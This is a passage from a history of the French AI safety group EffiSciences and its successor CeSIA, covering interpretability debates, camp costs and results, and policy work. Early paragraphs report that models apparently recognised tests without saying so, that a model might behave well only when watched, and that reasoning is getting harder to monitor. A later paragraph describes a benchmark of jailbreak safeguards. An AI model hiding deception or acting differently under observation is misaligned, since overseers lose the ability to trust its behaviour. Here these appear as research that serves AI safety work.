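Dmitry Vaintrob's *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* (2025) calls Segerie's post largely well argued, then answers three general objections drawn from it. The first is that a network could in principle hide deception as securely as a cipher hides a message. Vaintrob accepts this but doubts that ordinary training produces such networks. Programmers can prove that some real software is correct, even though no method can do this for every possible program.

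The next objection is that a full account of every neuron would take too much work. Vaintrob agrees, but thinks it may also be unnecessary. Engineers can tell whether a bridge is stable without studying the crystals in its steel, and deception may likewise be visible at a level where only a few things happen at once. Vaintrob is most sympathetic to the third objection, that very capable AI may arrive before the tools are ready.

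Vaintrob does not consider any of these hopeful stories even 50% likely. They only have to be plausible, because the aim is to refute the view that interpretability cannot work at all. Segerie doesn't go quite that far in his post. He accepts that some researchers should probably work on interpretability, so the rebuttal doesn't refute his complaint about how many do.

Two leading teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's team announced that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining all of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult,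 as Segerie expected.

However, Lindsey's reasons for doing this work count against Segerie's main alternative. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People who read only what a model writes may miss more, and Anthropic also wants to inspect its internal activity. Hubinger's objection looks stronger now than it did in 2023.

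In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe its internal activity in text and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Leaving out too much makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it in its output. The researchers supported this finding with independent methods.

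Recognising a test is different from deceiving the testers, but a system that behaved well only under observation would need to recognise when it was being tested. The result is therefore an advance on 2023, when Segerie could write that interpretability had taught researchers nothing about deception. Anthropic now bases some monitors for its deployed models on tools that translate activity into text, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

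Other researchers are more hopeful about understanding whole networks. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

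If these results hold up, they weaken one of Segerie's arguments against listing a network's features, that researchers would have to search every combination of neurons to find them. They do not answer the objection about the gun, because researchers could understand that neuron perfectly and still not know whether the network was dangerous.

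## Results, the shortage of research posts and the creation of CeSIA

Between January 2022 and the end of June 2023, EffiSciences reached 700 students with its AI safety work, and 43 people became what it called "highly engaged". It estimated that their combined work was equivalent to that of 23 full-time workers. These figures, reported by Dana and colleagues, include the large hackathon and the first camp.

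### Who the association counted

The figure of 700 includes people who had very different amounts of contact with the association. Published attendance figures for the programmes add up to 541, including 250 people who only heard an introductory lecture. About ten of the 250 were still in touch with the association afterwards. The total probably counts some people more than once, since most of the Lovelace students had already been to a camp.

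The 43 highly engaged people were convinced that AI risk was a serious problem and were already working on it. Dana and colleagues count internships and policy jobs as such work, but also studying, writing blog posts and helping to teach courses. Someone could therefore be highly engaged without having found a research post, or even having looked for one. Dana and colleagues also report that 30 students were already steering their careers towards AI safety research or field-building.

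At least 17 of the 43 came from outside the courses, camps and hackathons. The two French ML4Good camps produced 16 highly involved people and the two educational hackathons produced three. Five students from the Turing Seminar were looking for further training and two were going to teach the course the following year, which brings the total to at most 26. Many of the others were probably the people running the association. It also took credit for the work of its own founders and volunteers, on the grounds that founding the AI safety unit had brought them into the field.

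Counting them is reasonable, because a volunteer who spends evenings teaching AI safety is doing field-building. But they are a poor guide to what another camp or course would achieve, because the association cannot be founded again.

### Counterfactual full-time equivalents

EffiSciences compared its programmes by "counterfactual full-time equivalent", its estimate of how much full-time work people would do on AI safety in the coming months because of the association. For example, a student who would otherwise have done no AI safety work and now works on it half time adds 0.5, as does someone who would have worked half time anyway and now works full time. Someone who would have worked full time regardless adds nothing.

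This is a better measure than attendance, but it depends on knowing what people would have done otherwise, and the association was judging its own influence. It is also unclear how much the association subtracted for work that people would have done anyway. Dana and colleagues define the measure counterfactually, but they also describe the 23 as the total time that the 43 people spend working. That is slightly more than half time each, which would be plausible for a group of mostly students even if the association had subtracted nothing.

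ML4Good accounted for 7.4 of the 23 equivalents, or 3.7 for each camp. The camps' effect is difficult to judge because EffiSciences selected trainees for strong motivation, and they had agreed to spend ten days of their holidays on the subject. Some would surely have entered AI safety without the camp. Some may also have attended a training day first, since EffiSciences used those days to find candidates, which makes it hard to divide the credit between the training days and the camps.

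A fairer test would be to check how many of the applicants who narrowly missed a place got involved anyway. Dana and colleagues report no such comparison, and with only 36 trainees it would not have been very precise.

The measure also covers only the next few months. A student who works full time for one summer and then takes a job in finance counts as much as one who stays in the field for 30 years. Most of the value of field-building comes from the students who stay, and in June 2023 it was too early to know who they were.

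The figures also understate the results in some ways, because they exclude the camps that EffiSciences helped other groups run abroad and what Dana and colleagues call instrumental value, such as the standing that the seminar gave the association with universities.

### What it cost to recruit someone

Dana and colleagues published enough figures for a rough comparison of three programmes.

| Programme | Participants | Result by June 2023 | Known cost | Cost per involved person |
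|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good, two French camps | 36 | 16 highly involved | about €32,400 | about €2,000 |
| Educational hackathons, two | about 150 | 3 highly involved | about €12,000 | about €4,000 |
| Turing Seminar, three courses | 40 | 5 seeking further training | no figure | no figure |

The camps cost €900 for each of their 36 participants, or about €4,400 for each of the 7.4 full-time equivalents recruited. On these figures, the camps recruited people at half the cost of the hackathons, and 44% of camp participants became highly involved, compared with 2% of hackathon participants.

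The price may leave out staff time, which would be a large omission for a camp with two teachers on site for ten days and weeks of preparation. Grants for similar camps suggest a higher cost. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $40,377 for the German ML4Good camp. If that camp had the usual 16 to 20 trainees, this comes to between $2,000 and $2,500 per trainee, more than twice the French figure. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp 2024* records a grant of €53,000 for the following year's camp. Organisers do not always spend a whole grant, and some of the money may have gone on salaries or travel that the French camps didn't pay for.

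If the French camps really cost €2,000 per participant, each highly involved person cost about €4,500 and each full-time equivalent about €9,700. The hackathons would then look slightly cheaper per recruit, but their €12,000 may well leave out staff time too. The cost figures therefore don't show which format was better value. A much larger share of camp participants got involved, which differences in accounting cannot explain, though the camps started with keener people.

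The seminar is the hardest to assess. It mainly took Segerie's time, and only about one student in eight got as far as wanting more training, which is a weaker result than already working on the problem. But a low rate is to be expected, because the students were taking a course for credit and had not applied to join a field.

### Too few places to do research

EffiSciences could persuade and train students faster than they could find research work. Dana and colleagues wrote that "the existing pipelines are clogged". Many of the association's former students could not find a first internship or research programme, and it was hard to progress without one.

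The best-known route was SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, but Dana and colleagues did not think they could rely on it alone. Such places are expensive. Two grants for the fourth round of SERI MATS total about $1.67 million, roughly 40 times the grant for the German camp on the same list. A research programme has to support people for months and find each of them a mentor, while a bootcamp has to house and feed them for ten days.

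The shortage also makes the count of 23 full-time equivalents less secure. A student studying full time in the hope of an internship counts as fully engaged under the association's definition, but will probably give up if they don't get one. Dana and colleagues advised other field-builders to get new trainees into small research projects soon after an event, rather than leave them with vague plans to improve their skills.

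They planned to open internships at EffiSciences the following year, where students could get their first research experience before applying to laboratories or for doctorates. They were also considering an AI safety laboratory in Paris, since they saw an opportunity at a top university. In the longer term, they wanted public institutions to create research posts and both public and private funders to pay for projects. They hoped that some established French researchers would adapt their existing work towards safety, which would add supervisors as well as posts.

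Technical people could also work on governance. The roadmap mentions research on policy for computing power, forecasts of AI progress and safety benchmarks, and proposes more governance projects at the end of future camps. EffiSciences also wanted to speak about AI risk in the French media, which now covered AI regularly. Its earlier media appearances had only been about its general approach.

The roadmap also called for more bootcamps abroad, which would send more people towards the same few research posts. EffiSciences had one research intern at the time, so its own internships would have had to grow very quickly to keep up. There is still a case for doing both, because the best candidates from ten countries will be stronger than the best from one. That helps the organisations that are hiring, but not the trainees they don't hire.

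### Money until April 2024

The association had started on small sums. Open Philanthropy, which described it as a university student group, once gave it $9,600 to encourage students towards research on existential risks. That was enough for about ten places at a camp.

When EffiSciences applied for funding on Manifund, its most recent funding, from Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, would last until the end of April 2024. It asked for enough to cover up to 12 more months, some of which it would spend on research posts and internships, camps abroad, and writing about AI safety. It also wanted to bring AI safety and AI ethics researchers together, because it thought the two groups had got on badly in other countries.

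The application lists two ways the project could fail. First, fewer talented students would join if French people came to think poorly of AI safety or of EffiSciences, so the association planned to talk to people on different sides of the debate. Second, the people it trained might struggle to find internships or jobs. EffiSciences hoped to prevent this by offering research posts itself or together with the ENS in Paris.

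The association also hoped to use its position to influence French policy, "although with extreme care". Policy became one of its main activities within months.

### A centre for AI safety

EffiSciences set up the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in the spring of 2024. CeSIA gave the month as May in a funding request on Manifund and as March in a later public announcement. CeSIA was not a separate legal entity at first, but operated as part of EffiSciences. Berthet told a would-be donor to give to EffiSciences and promised to pass the money on.

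Most of the leaders came from the association. Segerie became executive director, and Berthet, who was still running EffiSciences, became head of operations. Manuel Bimich, who had worked with the AI unit since its early days, took charge of strategy. Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, joined part time as scientific director. The first head of research was Alexandre Variengien, second author on the "Mary" and "John" study that Segerie had cited when arguing against interpretability.

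Other people from the association's earlier work soon took on roles too. Jonathan Claybrough and Agatha Duzan, who had entered the December 2022 hackathon together, both joined the board, and Claybrough also coordinated a project on AI risks. Siméon Campos became an adviser. This is good evidence that EffiSciences kept people involved for more than a few months, though several of them were now doing more field-building and policy work rather than the research the association had hoped its students would go into.

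CeSIA budgeted $338,000 for its first 12 months and had raised $150,000 when it published its funding request. The budget included $212,000 for salaries and $50,000, about 15%, for research grants and internships. This was a modest start on the shortage of research places compared with the laboratory that CeSIA's predecessor had considered opening.

In 2023, Dana and colleagues had said that a lack of internships and doctoral places was holding the field back. CeSIA instead argued in its announcement that policymakers and the public understand too little about the risks, which will hold up technical solutions, and that AI safety is fundamentally a coordination problem. Segerie had taken a similar position in the post against interpretability. France was also a good place to act on this view, because its government had expressed strong reservations about the European Union's AI Act and was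 about to host an international AI summit in February 2025.

The centre therefore added policy work and public advocacy to its teaching. It held round tables with companies such as Mistral AI and with French regulators, and helped draft the code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the AI Act. It published an article with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio calling for "red lines", limits that AI developers must not cross. It also advised French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos had more than three million views in a month.

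CeSIA's main technical project, BELLS, tests safeguards, the separate systems that monitor a language model and try to catch misuse. This misuse includes "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round the model's restrictions. Every safeguard the team tested detected less than 34.2% of the jailbreaks in at least one set. CeSIA chose such projects partly because they help its policy work, since a public body that wants to test AI systems has a reason to talk to people who have built a test.

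### Too many things at once?

Neel Nanda, whose list of arguments for interpretability Segerie had attacked the year before, read the funding request and praised Variengien's work. But Nanda thought advocacy, research and field-building were very different things for such a small, new organisation to attempt together, and asked why it had chosen to do so.

Berthet agreed that this was a fair point and that CeSIA might have to narrow its work. For the moment, Berthet thought it worth trying several approaches to find out which had the most impact. All three seemed important for making France take safety more seriously, and more than 15 volunteers could share the work. The three approaches also supported one another, because teaching brought in volunteers and the technical work helped CeSIA gain access to public institutions.

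The reply is convincing about teaching, which the team had done for two years, and about research, where a few people were working on a single project. It is weaker on advocacy. CeSIA had not yet begun policy advocacy as such, was still recruiting someone to lead it, and had about half of one employee's time for public awareness. In its funding request, CeSIA admits that people who know both the subject and the policy world are hard to find, and warns that the centre could polarise the French debate, which would do more harm than a badly attended course.

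CeSIA later narrowed its stated focus. In a 2026 CV, Segerie describes a team of seven whose three priorities are French policy, European regulation and an international agreement on red lines. Teaching continues but is not one of the three priorities, and a separate organisation now runs the bootcamps. EffiSciences continued to work on biological risks and held its first biosecurity bootcamp, with 14 participants, in March 2025.

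### ML4Good and the course by 2026

ML4Good kept growing after it left the association. Open Philanthropy gave £82,300 for two British camps, and its *ML4Good* (2025) records a grant of £114,504 to the new organisation. The organisation's first executive director was Nia Gardner, who had helped organise the 2023 German camp. The European Union's Erasmus+ programme has also funded some camps. According to Segerie's CV, other groups have repeated the camp more than 20 times, and former participants work at the EU AI Office, Mistral and elsewhere. Segerie also writes that "hundreds of professionals" have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. Twenty camps of 18 people would have trained 360, so unless many of these professionals came through CeSIA's other work, more than half of the camps' participants would have moved into such careers, a higher rate than in 2023. Segerie still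 teaches the Turing Seminar at ENS Ulm and in the MVA, and more than 1,000 students have used the *AI Safety Atlas*, the textbook that grew out of the seminar.
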